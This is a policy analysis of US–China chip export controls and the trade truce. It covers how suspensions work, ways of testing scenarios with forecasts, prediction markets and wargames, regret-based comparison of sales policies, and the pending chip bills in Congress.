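The model handles long horizons well, where an event tree would have thousands of paths, but it loses detail within each period. The open conflict of October 2025 lasted three weeks, from China's rare-earth announcement to the Busan meeting, so a planner who recorded the state every two months could have missed it. The simple version also assumes that a truce has the same outlook whether it has lasted two years or followed a trade war last month, which is hard to accept given the effects of past controls.

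### How de-escalation works

The main method of de-escalation since 2025 has been for each side to suspend a control in return for the other doing the same. The law firm Jones Day (2025) describes how closely the two sides' suspensions matched in the Busan exchange. One of the suspended Chinese rules extended restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, much as the US Affiliates Rule did. Neither government had to trust the other for long, because each kept a finished rule that it could restore, an arrangement Schelling might have recognised as an exchange of hostages.

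When a government suspends export controls, companies often return to an older set of controls instead of free trade. For example, gallium exports to the United States still need ordinary Chinese licences during the truce, as Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" on Rare-Earth Export Controls* explains. A scenario that assumes unrestricted mineral supplies during a truce is therefore too optimistic.

Short renewals let both governments keep negotiating without settling the difficult questions, but they are hard on companies. MNI's *MOFCOM Touts 'Stable Supply Chains' After US Affiliate Rule Suspension*, written when the first stay was a year long, warned that repeated extensions could make firms reluctant to sign long-term contracts. The two-month extension makes this problem worse because a one-year contract now faces about six deadlines. If the stay had an independent 25 percent chance of lapsing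 at each deadline, it would have an 18 percent chance of surviving all six.

That may be too pessimistic, since a truce that expires more often isn't necessarily more fragile. If the risk depends on elapsed time rather than the number of deadlines, a 25 percent chance of a lapse over a year means a risk of about 5 percent in each two-month period. Planners should decide which assumption to use before they change the length of a period in a model. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a deadline makes it possible for a truce to lapse by default but also pushes officials to renew it.

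A suspension can provide for the measure's return, as it did with the Affiliates Rule. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the pause would reduce licence applications by 245 over the year and that the paperwork would resume when the rule took effect again.

Schelling observed that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it gives up the power to stop it. Automatic return makes the threat slightly more believable, since Washington can carry it out by doing nothing. But BIS can also cancel it with a page or two of text, and Beijing knows this. Automatic return probably does more to make escalation politically easier, because no leader has to announce a new restriction.

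Lifting a control doesn't restore the situation before it. Crowell & Moring maintain that some duties continue during the stay of the Affiliates Rule, including record-keeping and Red Flag 29. Red Flag 29 is a warning sign in BIS guidance that requires an exporter who knows a customer has listed owners to find out how much they own. This duty is hard to reconcile with BIS's notice, which suspends all the changes the rule made. Exporters who follow the firm's cautious advice still bear much of the rule's cost during the stay.

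Companies can also face new risks when they try to protect themselves. Before the Miami summit, a US government advisory warned that new Chinese regulations could lead China to confiscate the assets of companies that comply with American export controls, and could create risks for companies that diversify their suppliers. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the warning and said the regulations target no particular country. A company that moved its purchases out of China during the October 2025 dispute might now hesitate to do so again.

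The H20 is the clearest case of a reversal that restored few sales. Chinese companies reportedly bought around 1 million of these Nvidia chips in 2024, or about 250,000 a quarter, according to RANE. In the quarter to October 2025, after Washington had again promised licences, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them. That is about 4,000 chips at roughly $12,000 each, the price implied by RANE's estimate that Nvidia's unsold stock of 1.3 million chips was worth $16 billion.

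## How can the scenarios be tested?

Nobody can check a scenario for 2027 until 2027, but a planner can often check its assumptions sooner, because someone has usually relied on them before. In August 2025 the risk-analysis firm RANE assumed that Washington would hold back on export controls while trade talks went well, and a planner could easily assume the same about January. Events since then give some idea of how often that assumption holds. Where there is no record, a planner can consult forecasters and prediction markets, ask people to play the governments' parts, or change the numbers in a model until the plan fails.

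### Checking old forecasts

To score a forecast of the form "if A, then B", a planner has to find A, B and a time limit in the text. RANE wrote that the White House would "likely remain restrained" on new export restrictions as long as negotiations kept producing truce extensions or a trade deal. It expected a near halt in significant US technology restrictions on China for the rest of 2025, if not longer. RANE had good reasons to expect this, since the Financial Times had reported that BIS had instructions to avoid tough measures before a Trump–Xi meeting, and the Commerce Department had delayed wider restrictions on Huawei in Trump's first term to protect trade talks.

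The condition was met at Busan and again in September 2026, when the trade truce was extended. China welcomed the extension as good for economic cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Washington still acted against the forecast twice, with the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and the remote access rule in November 2026, less than eight weeks after the extension.

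RANE's forecast looks better when judged month by month. Of the 15 months from September 2025 to November 2026, only those two brought a major new American export control aimed at China's access to technology. A forecast of no major new control each month would have been right 13 times out of 15. At that rate, the chance of at least one new control in any two months is about 25 percent, close to the 30 percent in the event tree for the two months after 10 January. But if one fewer month had brought a new control, the chance would be 13 percent, and if one more had, it would be 36 percent, so the record supports the 30 percent only loosely.

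| Forecast | Condition | Prediction | Did the condition occur? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANE, August 2025 | Talks keep producing extensions or a deal | Washington holds back on export restrictions | Yes | Wrong twice, right in between |
| RANE, August 2025 | Talks fall apart | Washington adds export restrictions | No | No score |
| IFP, October 2025 | Beijing cares about not falling further behind in AI | Chinese limits on Nvidia purchases end soon or narrow | Outsiders can't tell | Few chips admitted |
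| Phillips-Robins, 2025 | Washington licenses H200 sales | Sales stay far below millions of chips | Yes | Right so far |
| Analysts quoted by CNA, November 2026 | Washington adds further restrictions | Beijing answers in kind | Perhaps | Open |

When IFP made its forecast, Chinese regulators had just banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. IFP argued that Chinese factories made too few chips for Beijing to sustain the ban and still meet demand. It suggested that Beijing might be giving Huawei a head start until its supply ran out, or holding out for the more powerful B30A. Washington offered the H200 instead, and more than a year later Beijing has still let in few of them. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October could count as a narrowing of the limits, but Nvidia has since stopped shipping.

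IFP's forecast is hard to score because it applied only "if Beijing values not falling even further behind". If the limits had ended, IFP would have been right. Because they have mostly continued, IFP can reply that Beijing valued something else more. A testable version would use observable events, such as "If BIS has licensed at least 500,000 H200s by June 2026, China will import at least 250,000 by the end of the year."

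Phillips-Robins predicted the outcome correctly, but probably for the wrong reason. He expected Washington to limit chip deliveries, but Beijing seems to have done more to limit them. A planner who used his reasoning in a scenario for 2027 would watch the wrong government. Scoring only the outcome would miss this error, so it helps to record the expected reason with each forecast.

The analysts' claim about retaliation shows a similar problem with B. Washington proposed a new tariff on 25 November, and five days later Beijing announced licence requirements for robot exports. Whether that was an answer "in kind" depends on whether the planner believes the official explanation that the robot controls concern military uses. A planner could settle this in advance by counting any new Chinese export control within 30 days as retaliation, whatever reason Beijing gives.

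Forecasts picked out after the event are also a biased sample, because people remember the striking successes and failures. Planners can best avoid this by recording their own forecasts now, with dates, and scoring all of them later.

### The Brier score

RANE's "likely" could mean 60 percent or 90 percent. With a number, a planner can measure how wrong the forecast was. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

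Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a wrong forecast made with complete certainty scores 1, so lower is better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

For example, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, can buy a contract that pays $1 if at least one H200 reaches mainland China before 2027. The price in cents is roughly the traders' probability in percent. According to Octagon AI's *Nvidia H200 chips delivered to China before 2027?* (2026), that probability jumped from 7 to 79 percent on 19 May and stood at 80 percent on 27 May. Octagon AI's own model gave 71 percent.

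| Forecast | Score if a chip arrives | Score if none arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent, before the jump | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| 50 percent, for comparison | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 71 percent, Octagon AI's model | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| 80 percent, after the jump | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The first column now looks more likely to apply. A US official told Congress in July that shipments had begun, and Nvidia has reported licensed sales. But Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong, which doesn't count as mainland China under the contract.

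Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70 percent. If they say 70, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they say 100, it rises to 0.30, which is worse, because they expect to be wrong three times in ten and each miss scores 1.

One score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The traders who priced the event at 7 percent in early May had seen months of Chinese refusals, and events with a 7 percent chance sometimes happen. A planner needs dozens of scored forecasts to separate skill from luck, and the truce has produced only a handful of deadlines.

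### Why some forecasts never get a score

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. RANE's prediction that Washington would add restrictions if talks fell apart remains untested. The closest case was in October 2025, when Trump threatened software controls but never imposed them.

The same will happen to many forecasts about January. In the event tree, China's October 2025 rare-earth controls have an 80 percent chance of returning if the truce lapses. If the governments extend the truce instead, nobody will learn whether 80 percent was a better estimate than 5 or 95 percent. Planners most need accurate estimates for the severe branches, which they can check least often.

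Even if the truce lapsed, the outcome would be only weak evidence for choosing between forecasts. Suppose one adviser says the controls would return with 80 percent probability and another says 50. If the truce lapses and the controls return, the evidence favours the first adviser by only 80 to 50, or 1.6 to 1. Four lapses in a row, each followed by the return of the controls, would favour the first adviser by about 6.6 to 1.

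A planner can get some feedback by asking the same forecasters about milder conditions that occur more often, such as "If BIS refuses a licence for a Malaysian data centre, will China's commerce ministry respond publicly within a week?" or "If Washington delays the $30 billion of tariff cuts past January, will China buy less American farm produce that month?" Good scores on these questions suggest a forecaster understands Beijing's habits, although Beijing might act differently if the talks broke down.

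### How markets price "if A, then B"

Traders can price a condition without a special contract. Suppose one contract pays $1 if BIS extends the Affiliates stay on 10 January, and trades at 60 cents. Another pays $1 if BIS extends the stay and also issues major chip controls by 10 March, and trades at 18 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives the chance of new controls after an extension:

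18 ÷ 60 = 30 percent

Dividing one price by the other magnifies small errors. If one price is 3 cents too high and the other 3 cents too low, the answer could be 15 ÷ 63 = 24 percent or 21 ÷ 57 = 37 percent. Some markets avoid this by taking bets on B that they cancel and refund if A doesn't happen, but few people want to tie up money in a bet that will probably be cancelled, so these markets tend to attract little trading.

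A conditional probability also doesn't measure what would happen if an official caused the condition. Suppose forecasters say there is a 20 percent chance of Chinese retaliation if Washington issues a new chip rule. They may be assuming that Washington would issue one only when it expected Beijing to stay calm. An official who used that figure for a rule issued the week before the Miami summit would probably underestimate the risk.

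### What forecasters have said about chip sales

Several public questions on chip controls in 2026 are useful mostly as lessons in wording. In Metaculus' *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed to be exported to China*, about 1,800 people forecast whether Washington would permit this before 14 March 2026. The answer was no, which fits the January BIS rule that left the presumption of denial in place for chips above the H200 class.

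Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a similar question with a later deadline. In May 2026, its market *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* showed a 24 percent chance of this happening by 1 April 2027. The market is small, and its creator at first confused the export controls with the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises American chip factories. Trump suggested in November that even Blackwell sales were two or three years away, so a 24 percent chance that Nvidia will sell its top chips to China by April now looks much too high.

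A planner who uses a prediction-market price in a scenario needs to check that the contract covers the same event as the scenario. In one market listed by Struct, which tracks prediction-market trading, people bet on whether the Trump administration would announce relief from export restrictions on AI technology by 22 May 2026. It drew 385 traders and $41,000 of trading. The rules counted any suspension, reduction or exemption but excluded "expressions of openness". Trump's November remark about Blackwells would not have qualified, but a formal reduction in testing requirements would have, even if it didn't change sales.

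The Kalshi market has the same weakness. It pays out if even a single chip is sold, so an 80 percent price is compatible with sales of one chip or one million. The market was also very thin, with about $7,000 in total trading and $1,300 still at stake, so one trader with a few hundred dollars could probably have moved the price. In one passage, Octagon AI attributes the jump on 19 May to news of licences, but in another it finds no clear cause. Reuters had reported the licences five days before the jump, and the traders' comments that Octagon AI summarises still refer to an 8 percent chance.

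These questions don't cover whether the truce will survive 10 January, but a planner can ask a panel of specialists, provided the wording is unambiguous. People could disagree about the answer to "Will the truce hold?" if BIS extended its stay while China restored its port fees. A question with only one answer would be "Will BIS file for publication, before the end of 10 January 2027, a notice that extends the stay of the Affiliates Rule?"

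### Games with human players

In a policy game, players act as governments, face a crisis and decide over several rounds how to respond. Most of these games have covered trade wars or a crisis over Taiwan.

The closest match to the current dispute is *Beyond the Brink* (Goodman, Kennedy and Reinsch, 2019), which modelled how a US–China economic conflict could escalate and later ease. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested the model in two one-day simulations with experts and former officials. CSIS concluded that the simulations and later events had validated the model "to a surprising extent". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the team also used the simulations to refine the model rather than keeping it fixed during the test.

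The think tank CNAS ran a trade-war game on 17 March 2025, two weeks before Trump announced his worldwide tariffs. *Game Over?* (Kilcrease and Gertz, 2025) describes five teams of former officials and specialists, representing the United States, China, Europe, North America (Canada and Mexico) and the rest of the world. The organisers imposed most of the American tariffs at the start, and the American team could add or remove others. Teams could retaliate, negotiate, buy American goods or make deals that excluded the United States. The organisers played the president and could overturn any American decision, to represent Trump's personal style.

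The American team reached deals with Europe, its neighbours and some others, and several partners agreed to act against China. The European and North American teams also played down security disputes to keep the trade talks going. Zhao Minghao's view that Beijing is keeping the chip dispute apart from the truce describes similar behaviour, but by a rival rather than an ally. The main lessons are about how America's partners bargain, so they are of limited help in predicting how China will respond to a chip rule.

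Kilcrease and Gertz caution that the result isn't a prediction, since they ran the game once with one set of players. The American players used steady tariffs that the other teams believed in, but Kilcrease and Gertz think the real tariff policy was so erratic that it damaged Washington's credibility as a negotiator.

Two other games concern chips directly, but their scenarios start with Taiwan. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes a game run at the research organisation RAND in which China puts Taiwan under a quarantine. The players formed three American teams, representing the executive branch, Congress and companies that use chips. The teams deliberated in separate rooms to imitate how these groups normally work apart. Nobody played China; the organisers announced its moves and ruled out war.

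In one version, Taiwan accepts unification and its factories keep running under Chinese control. The government teams wanted to act at once to protect American technology, while the companies feared clumsy action by their own government more than Chinese ownership. In the other, Taiwan resists and chip production stops. Both groups then wanted the government to ration supplies, so the companies' attitude to government control depended on whether they could still buy chips. Nvidia's current opposition to controls might also weaken if a dispute cut off its supplies, but there is no evidence yet from a chip designer's real decisions.

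The RAND players were also surprised by how much the industry depended on Taiwan, and some proposed remedies, such as stockpiling, that the organisers thought unrealistic. Unlike a spreadsheet, a game can reveal these gaps in knowledge and the likelihood that senior officials would spend the first days of a crisis asking for a briefing.

A virtual game run by CNAS (2022) included Chinese, American and Taiwanese teams and began with a worldwide shortage of the most advanced chips. The organisers concluded that China would probably combine economic, political, informational and military pressure below the level of war. They also found that the United States wanted safer supplies, while Taiwan hoped to stay indispensable, because its chip industry gives others a reason to protect it.

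Players also used economic weapons in several other games about a Taiwan crisis. The MIT Security Studies Program's *Flagship Games* describes a two-day game in June 2023 in which 30 experts played nearly a dozen countries. Gilboy and Heginbotham, in *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China*, report from their MIT game that China would suffer more than the United States and its allies if economic conflict escalated. WTTL, a trade newsletter, reports that the conclusion from another CNAS game, on sanctions before a possible war, was that the United States would have weak leverage if it acted without its partners. The two results are compatible, since a side can lose less overall and still fail to get what it wants.

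None of these games covers chip licences, expiring stays and summit diplomacy together. Players who expect a war over Taiwan have little reason to care about a two-month extension, so a planner can learn very little about January from their choices.

A planner could build a suitable game by borrowing from the others. Treasury and Commerce would need separate players because they disagreed over the remote access rule. RAND's game similarly had separate players for the White House, Congress and industry. China's commerce ministry, its internet regulator and Nvidia would also need players. Someone would play Trump, with the power to overrule his officials. The game could open on Monday 4 January with no notice from BIS and six days left.

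The game would also have to be played several times. The MIT programme and CSIS ran their 2024 nuclear game 15 times. If the truce lapsed in four of six sessions, comparing those four with the other two could show which decision made the difference, for instance whether Commerce told Treasury that the notice was late. The result wouldn't mean that the real chance of a lapse is 67 percent, since the sessions share the same designers and rules.

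### How well do players predict real decisions?

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), Kesten Green gave different groups descriptions of six real disputes. The groups didn't know the outcomes and had to pick them from a list.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement, without any special method | 28 percent |
| Game theorists | 37 percent |
| People playing the parties in the dispute | 64 percent |

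This supports using games rather than solo analysis. One possible reason is that players react to each other, while a lone analyst must imagine how each side would react. But the disputes Green studied were much smaller than a trade war, and he chose the possible outcomes in advance, whereas part of the difficulty in January 2027 is thinking of the outcomes.

Language models can play the roles in a scenario hundreds of times at low cost. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of language models with those of 214 national-security experts in a fictional US–China military crisis. The two groups agreed broadly but differed on individual actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, and their simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious. These faults may be smaller in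 the far more capable models released since. The experts' choices are also an uncertain guide to what governments would do.

A language model tested on past events may recall them instead of predicting them. For example, a model asked in December 2026 to play Beijing in October 2025 may have been trained on reports of the rare-earth controls. A fair test needs either a model trained before the events or a question about the future. Used carefully, language models can help planners find moves they had missed, but the share of simulated games that end in a lapse does not give the probability of a lapse.

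### Changing one input at a time

The tests so far concern what governments will do. A sensitivity analysis shows which numbers matter most to a plan. For the official who wants a compute ratio of at least four this year, the analysis starts with the newest inputs to the compute formula with fixed supply: 36.5 million H100-equivalents made by American designers, 1.1 million made by Chinese designers and 0.66 million smuggled. These inputs give a ratio of 15.3. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent.

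The table changes one input and holds the others fixed. It includes rented compute by moving the rented chips from the American total to the Chinese total.

| Input | Starting value | New value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms' share of chips outside China | 75 percent | 80 percent | 16.3 |
| Nvidia's share of US output | 63 percent | 75 percent | 12.8 |
| Chinese output | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 11.3 |
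| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 0.29 million | 19.5 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 1.6 million | 9.7 |
| Licensed H200s delivered | 0 | 879,000 | 9.9 |
| Licensed H200s delivered | 0 | 3.4 million | 4.7 |
| Rented compute | 0 | 0.67 million | 10.8 |
| Rented compute | 0 | 9 million | 1.7 |

The figure of 1.7 million for Chinese output assumes that Huawei makes 6 percent as much compute as Nvidia, the top of Epoch AI's range. Even at that level, Chinese output comes nowhere near breaking the plan. Only rented compute can break the plan alone, and only towards the top of its estimated range, which is very wide mostly because so little is known about the true amount. That range also overstates what renting could do in a single year, because it counts all the compute rented in May 2026, while the other rows count one year's chips.

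Changing one input would change others. Licensed sales would probably replace some smuggled and rented chips, so the true ratio in those rows would be higher than the table shows. If Washington instead cut off renting, smuggling would become more profitable, which would offset some of the gain officials expected.

### Working back from failure

For a reverse stress test, the official starts with a ratio of exactly four and looks for the combinations that produce it. With no licensed sales, American firms have 26.9 million H100-equivalents and Chinese firms 1.76 million. If Chinese firms rent r million of the American chips, the plan reaches its limit when:

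26.9 − r = 4 × (1.76 + r)

This gives r = 4.0 million. Repeating the calculation with different numbers of licensed H200s gives the following limits.

| Licensed H200s delivered | Rented compute that brings the ratio down to four |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 million |
| 879,000 (all approved by May) | 3.1 million |
| 2 million | 2.1 million |
| 3.4 million (all requested by May) | 0.7 million |
| 4.2 million | 0 |

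If factories could make extra chips for China, the last figure would rise from 4.2 million to 5.1 million.

The official then has to judge which failures could happen. Deliveries of 4.2 million H200s are very unlikely, because they would need almost five times the licences that BIS had approved by May and a Chinese government that wanted the chips. The first row requires Chinese firms to rent 4.0 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what they own from the year's supply. This also looks unlikely, because IFP estimated that overseas rentals would have provided nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

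A mixture of rentals and licensed sales is more worrying. If Chinese firms rented a third of their total compute this year and bought no licensed chips, the ratio would be about 9.8, well above four. If they still rented a third but also bought licensed H200s, the ratio would fall to four at 2.1 million chips. That is less than two-thirds of what Chinese firms had requested and about two and a half times what BIS had approved. If the official had looked only at sales, they would have put the limit at 4.2 million, twice as high.

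This failure requires Washington to approve more licences and treat data-centre applications generously, and Beijing to let its companies buy. Both decisions could easily come from one good summit. An official who tests only for a collapse in the talks would miss this failure because it results from the talks succeeding.

The limit of 2.1 million depends heavily on the pass mark the official chose. If the pass mark were a ratio of five, 1.5 million licensed H200s would be enough to fail, and if it were three, the limit would be 3.1 million. Testing the scenarios can't show which pass mark is right, so officials have to justify their choice on other grounds before they rely on the result.

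## Which policies and plans hold up across the scenarios?

A reverse stress test shows where one plan fails. To choose between plans, an official has to test several against the same scenarios and compare the results, without knowing which scenario will occur.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that hold up across many futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed it at the research organisation RAND and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst starts with the policies and uses a computer to run each one through hundreds or thousands of futures. The analyst then looks for what the failures have in common, changes the policy to prevent the most important failures, and runs it again. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the analyst instead gives each future a probability and picks the policy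 with the best average result.

Analysts consider probabilities only after narrowing the problem to a question such as "How likely are Chinese firms to rent more than 2 million chips?" They prefer a policy that does acceptably in nearly all the scenarios to one that does best in the expected scenario but badly in several others.

Their main example concerned economic growth and pollution over a century. No fixed policy they tried did well in every scenario. A policy that set a target and relaxed it if the cost ran too high did better. Chip controls can adapt too, but Beijing would know the conditions for relaxing them and could try to create those conditions.

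### Three policies in three futures

A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and that of the best available policy in that future. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The example below compares a ban on H200-class sales, a cap of 800,000 chips a year, and open sales. The quantities are assumptions.

- **Truce holds:** Beijing lets companies buy up to 3 million H200s, the volume that McGuire analysed.
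- **Truce lapses:** Beijing admits up to 400,000.
- **Buyers abstain:** the truce holds, but Beijing admits none.

American firms acquire 27.4 million H100-equivalents in the year. Chinese firms acquire 1.76 million from domestic production and smuggling, plus any chips they buy legally at $25,000 each. Factories can make extra chips for China.

| Policy | Truce holds | Truce lapses | Buyers abstain |
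|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ratio 15.6, sales $0 | Ratio 15.6, sales $0 | Ratio 15.6, sales $0 |
| Cap of 800,000 | Ratio 10.7, sales $20 billion | Ratio 12.7, sales $10 billion | Ratio 15.6, sales $0 |
| Open sales | Ratio 5.8, sales $75 billion | Ratio 12.7, sales $10 billion | Ratio 15.6, sales $0 |

The three policies give different results mainly when the truce holds. If it lapses, the cap doesn't limit sales, and if buyers choose not to buy, American policy on sales makes no difference.

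| Policy | Largest regret on the compute ratio | Largest regret on sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | $75 billion |
| Cap of 800,000 | 4.9 | $55 billion |
| Open sales | 9.8 | $0 |

An official who looks only at the ratio ranks the ban first, the cap next and open sales last. A chipmaker ranks them in the reverse order. An official who only needs the ratio to be at least four would see no difference in security, since all nine ratios meet that threshold, and would choose open sales for the money.

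The cap has a higher average regret than either the ban or open sales. Its regret is 50 percent of the worst possible on the ratio and 73 percent on sales, an average of 62 percent. The ban and open sales each average 50 percent, because each has zero regret on one measure and the maximum on the other. The cap does worse because the first chips to reach China lower the ratio most. If the official instead measures Chinese compute as a share of American compute, the cap's regret on that measure drops to 27 percent and the three policies tie. The cap is the best choice only for someone whose priority is avoiding the worst result on either measure.

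The sales figures also assume spare factory capacity. While Nvidia's shortage lasts, the ban costs almost no revenue and is at least as good on both measures.

If rare-earth controls stopped some factories after a lapse, the loss would be the same under every policy, so it would cancel out of the regrets. That is reasonable only if the policies don't affect the chance of a lapse. A ban might well make a lapse more likely, but the table leaves out any effect the policies have on which future occurs.

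### Where each policy breaks

A larger set of 54 futures shows what causes the failures. It includes every combination of the same three levels of Chinese purchases, three levels of smuggling (0.29, 0.66 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents), two levels of Chinese output (1.1 and 1.7 million) and three levels of rented American compute (none, 2 million and 4 million). The table gives the number of futures in which the ratio falls below four.

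| Policy | No renting (18 futures) | 2 million rented (18) | 4 million rented (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Cap of 800,000 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Open sales | 0 | 6 | 15 |

Even a total ban on sales fails in two-thirds of the scenarios when Chinese firms rent 4 million H100-equivalents. If they rent 2 million or fewer, the cap never fails, and open sales fail only if Beijing lets companies buy all 3 million chips. An official who sets the pass mark at four would therefore do better with a cap and strict limits on renting than with a ban and loose limits.

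Some of the values are much less likely than others, so the counts are not probabilities. A few failures are also very narrow, such as the mildest of the six for open sales, which has a ratio of 3.97.

### How real designs behave when the talks turn

A control consists of a formula and someone with the power to change it. Debates about chip controls often concentrate on the formula.

| Design | If talks go well | If talks break down | Who can loosen it |
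|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed performance threshold in a regulation | No change | No change | BIS, without notice |
| Threshold that follows Chinese chips | No change; it rises when Huawei improves | The same | BIS, unless Congress writes it into law |
| Cap on volume | Sales can rise to the cap | Beijing may buy less, so the cap stops mattering | BIS |
| Revocable licences | Approvals can speed up | Approvals can stop that day | Any official with authority over licences |
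| Statute | Sales that it bans stay banned | The president can add restrictions | Congress |

The Biden administration used a fixed threshold and lowered it over time. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the goal was to keep as large a lead as possible. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls this "freeze-in-place" and contrasts it with a "sliding scale", under which Washington allows exports of better chips as Chinese chips improve. Trump officials argued that a frozen limit would hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as its chips passed the limit.

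*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes a strict version of the sliding scale. It would allow only chips that match the best Chinese chip made in commercial quantities, so that Beijing couldn't raise the limit by unveiling a prototype. The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, so the rule would bar it today. Based on Huawei's roadmap, McGuire expects the company to have nothing better than the H200 until a chip due in late 2027, which would probably be widely available in 2028. Under the rule, H200 sales would start in about 2028, whatever happened at a summit.

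Rhodium Group objects that any sliding scale rewards Beijing for backing Huawei, because each better Huawei chip would also loosen the American limit. The Trump administration reportedly had a different scale in mind, which would allow exports of chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. That limit depends on American progress, so it would rise every year even if Huawei's chips did not improve.

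Volume limits tied to the American lead in installed compute are hard to apply because the size of that lead is uncertain. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the current 50 percent cap could allow as many as 2 million H200s, and they would prefer a total that keeps the lead at around 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to halt sales whenever the lead falls below 10 to 1. But Phillips-Robins and Tan put the current lead between 9 and 12 to 1, so it is unclear whether Moolenaar's rule would allow sales today.

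Much of the doubt concerns how many AI chips Huawei can make. The administration estimated that it could make 200,000 in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. The gap may be smaller than it looks. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as expecting up to 1.5 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon used to build the chips, but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of a memory shortage. Each 910C uses two dies, so 800,000 is roughly what Huawei could have made with enough memory.

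With an annual official estimate, any such error would lead to a year of wrongly approved or blocked orders. Moolenaar's rule does avoid the sliding scale's incentive. If China made more chips, it would lose access to American ones.

Licences respond fastest to the talks. The Commerce, State, Energy and Defense Departments all have a say in approvals, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Commerce Department can set an expiry date. Officials can also time approvals to serve other aims. Approvals for Saudi and Emirati buyers reportedly took six months partly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirates to deliver promised investments first. An exporter can't tell from a delay whether the cause is security, trade or investment.

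### The chip bills in Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the Congress that meets on 3 January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the chip bills may become law before then, because negotiators have agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

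- **The AI Overwatch Act** would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and give Congress more oversight of licences.
- **The Match Act** would restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign companies such as the Dutch firm ASML can sell to China. American officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on their companies directly.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way of tracking exported AI chips, by location or inventory.

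The Senate's version of the defence bill included all three. In January, the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the Overwatch bill by 42 votes to 2. Its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, later offered the measure as an amendment to the House defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*), but the version the House passed had no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

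Leaders in both chambers then approved adding the three measures to the final text. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, shortly before he opened a hearing with Huang, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the text, and Trump has to sign it.

Trump had not endorsed the bills by mid-November, although the White House had written provisions on overseas data centres into the Overwatch measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In 2025, by contrast, Nvidia and the White House removed a similar measure from the defence bill. A veto would not necessarily stop the bills, since Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defence bill within ten days. If the vote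 slips past 3 January, the bills must start again. The incoming Democratic leaders support chip limits, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of later laws uncertain.

As introduced in the House, US Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would have restricted the president's discretion most at the start. It would have cancelled every existing licence for covered chips and barred new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress a national security strategy. After that, officials would have had to send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it.

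FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976. That record suggests the bill's review would rarely stop a chip sale. Congress can block a sale only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019, Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and its partners, and Trump vetoed them. The bill's certification requirement might stop more sales. Officials would have to certify that a sale would not harm the American lead in installed processing power, and almost any sale shrinks that lead unless the chips replace smuggled ones.

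The Senate version of July 2026 was narrower. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), it would ban the most advanced chips for 18 months and require certifications before weaker ones could be licensed. Reports of the final text differ. Eastland describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban that also covers remote access.

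Trump has suggested that China might buy Blackwells in two or three years. An 18-month ban would end in mid-2028, before the earliest date he implied, so it would not block those sales. Under a permanent ban, he would need a new law to allow them. Until Congress publishes the text, a chipmaker should plan for both.

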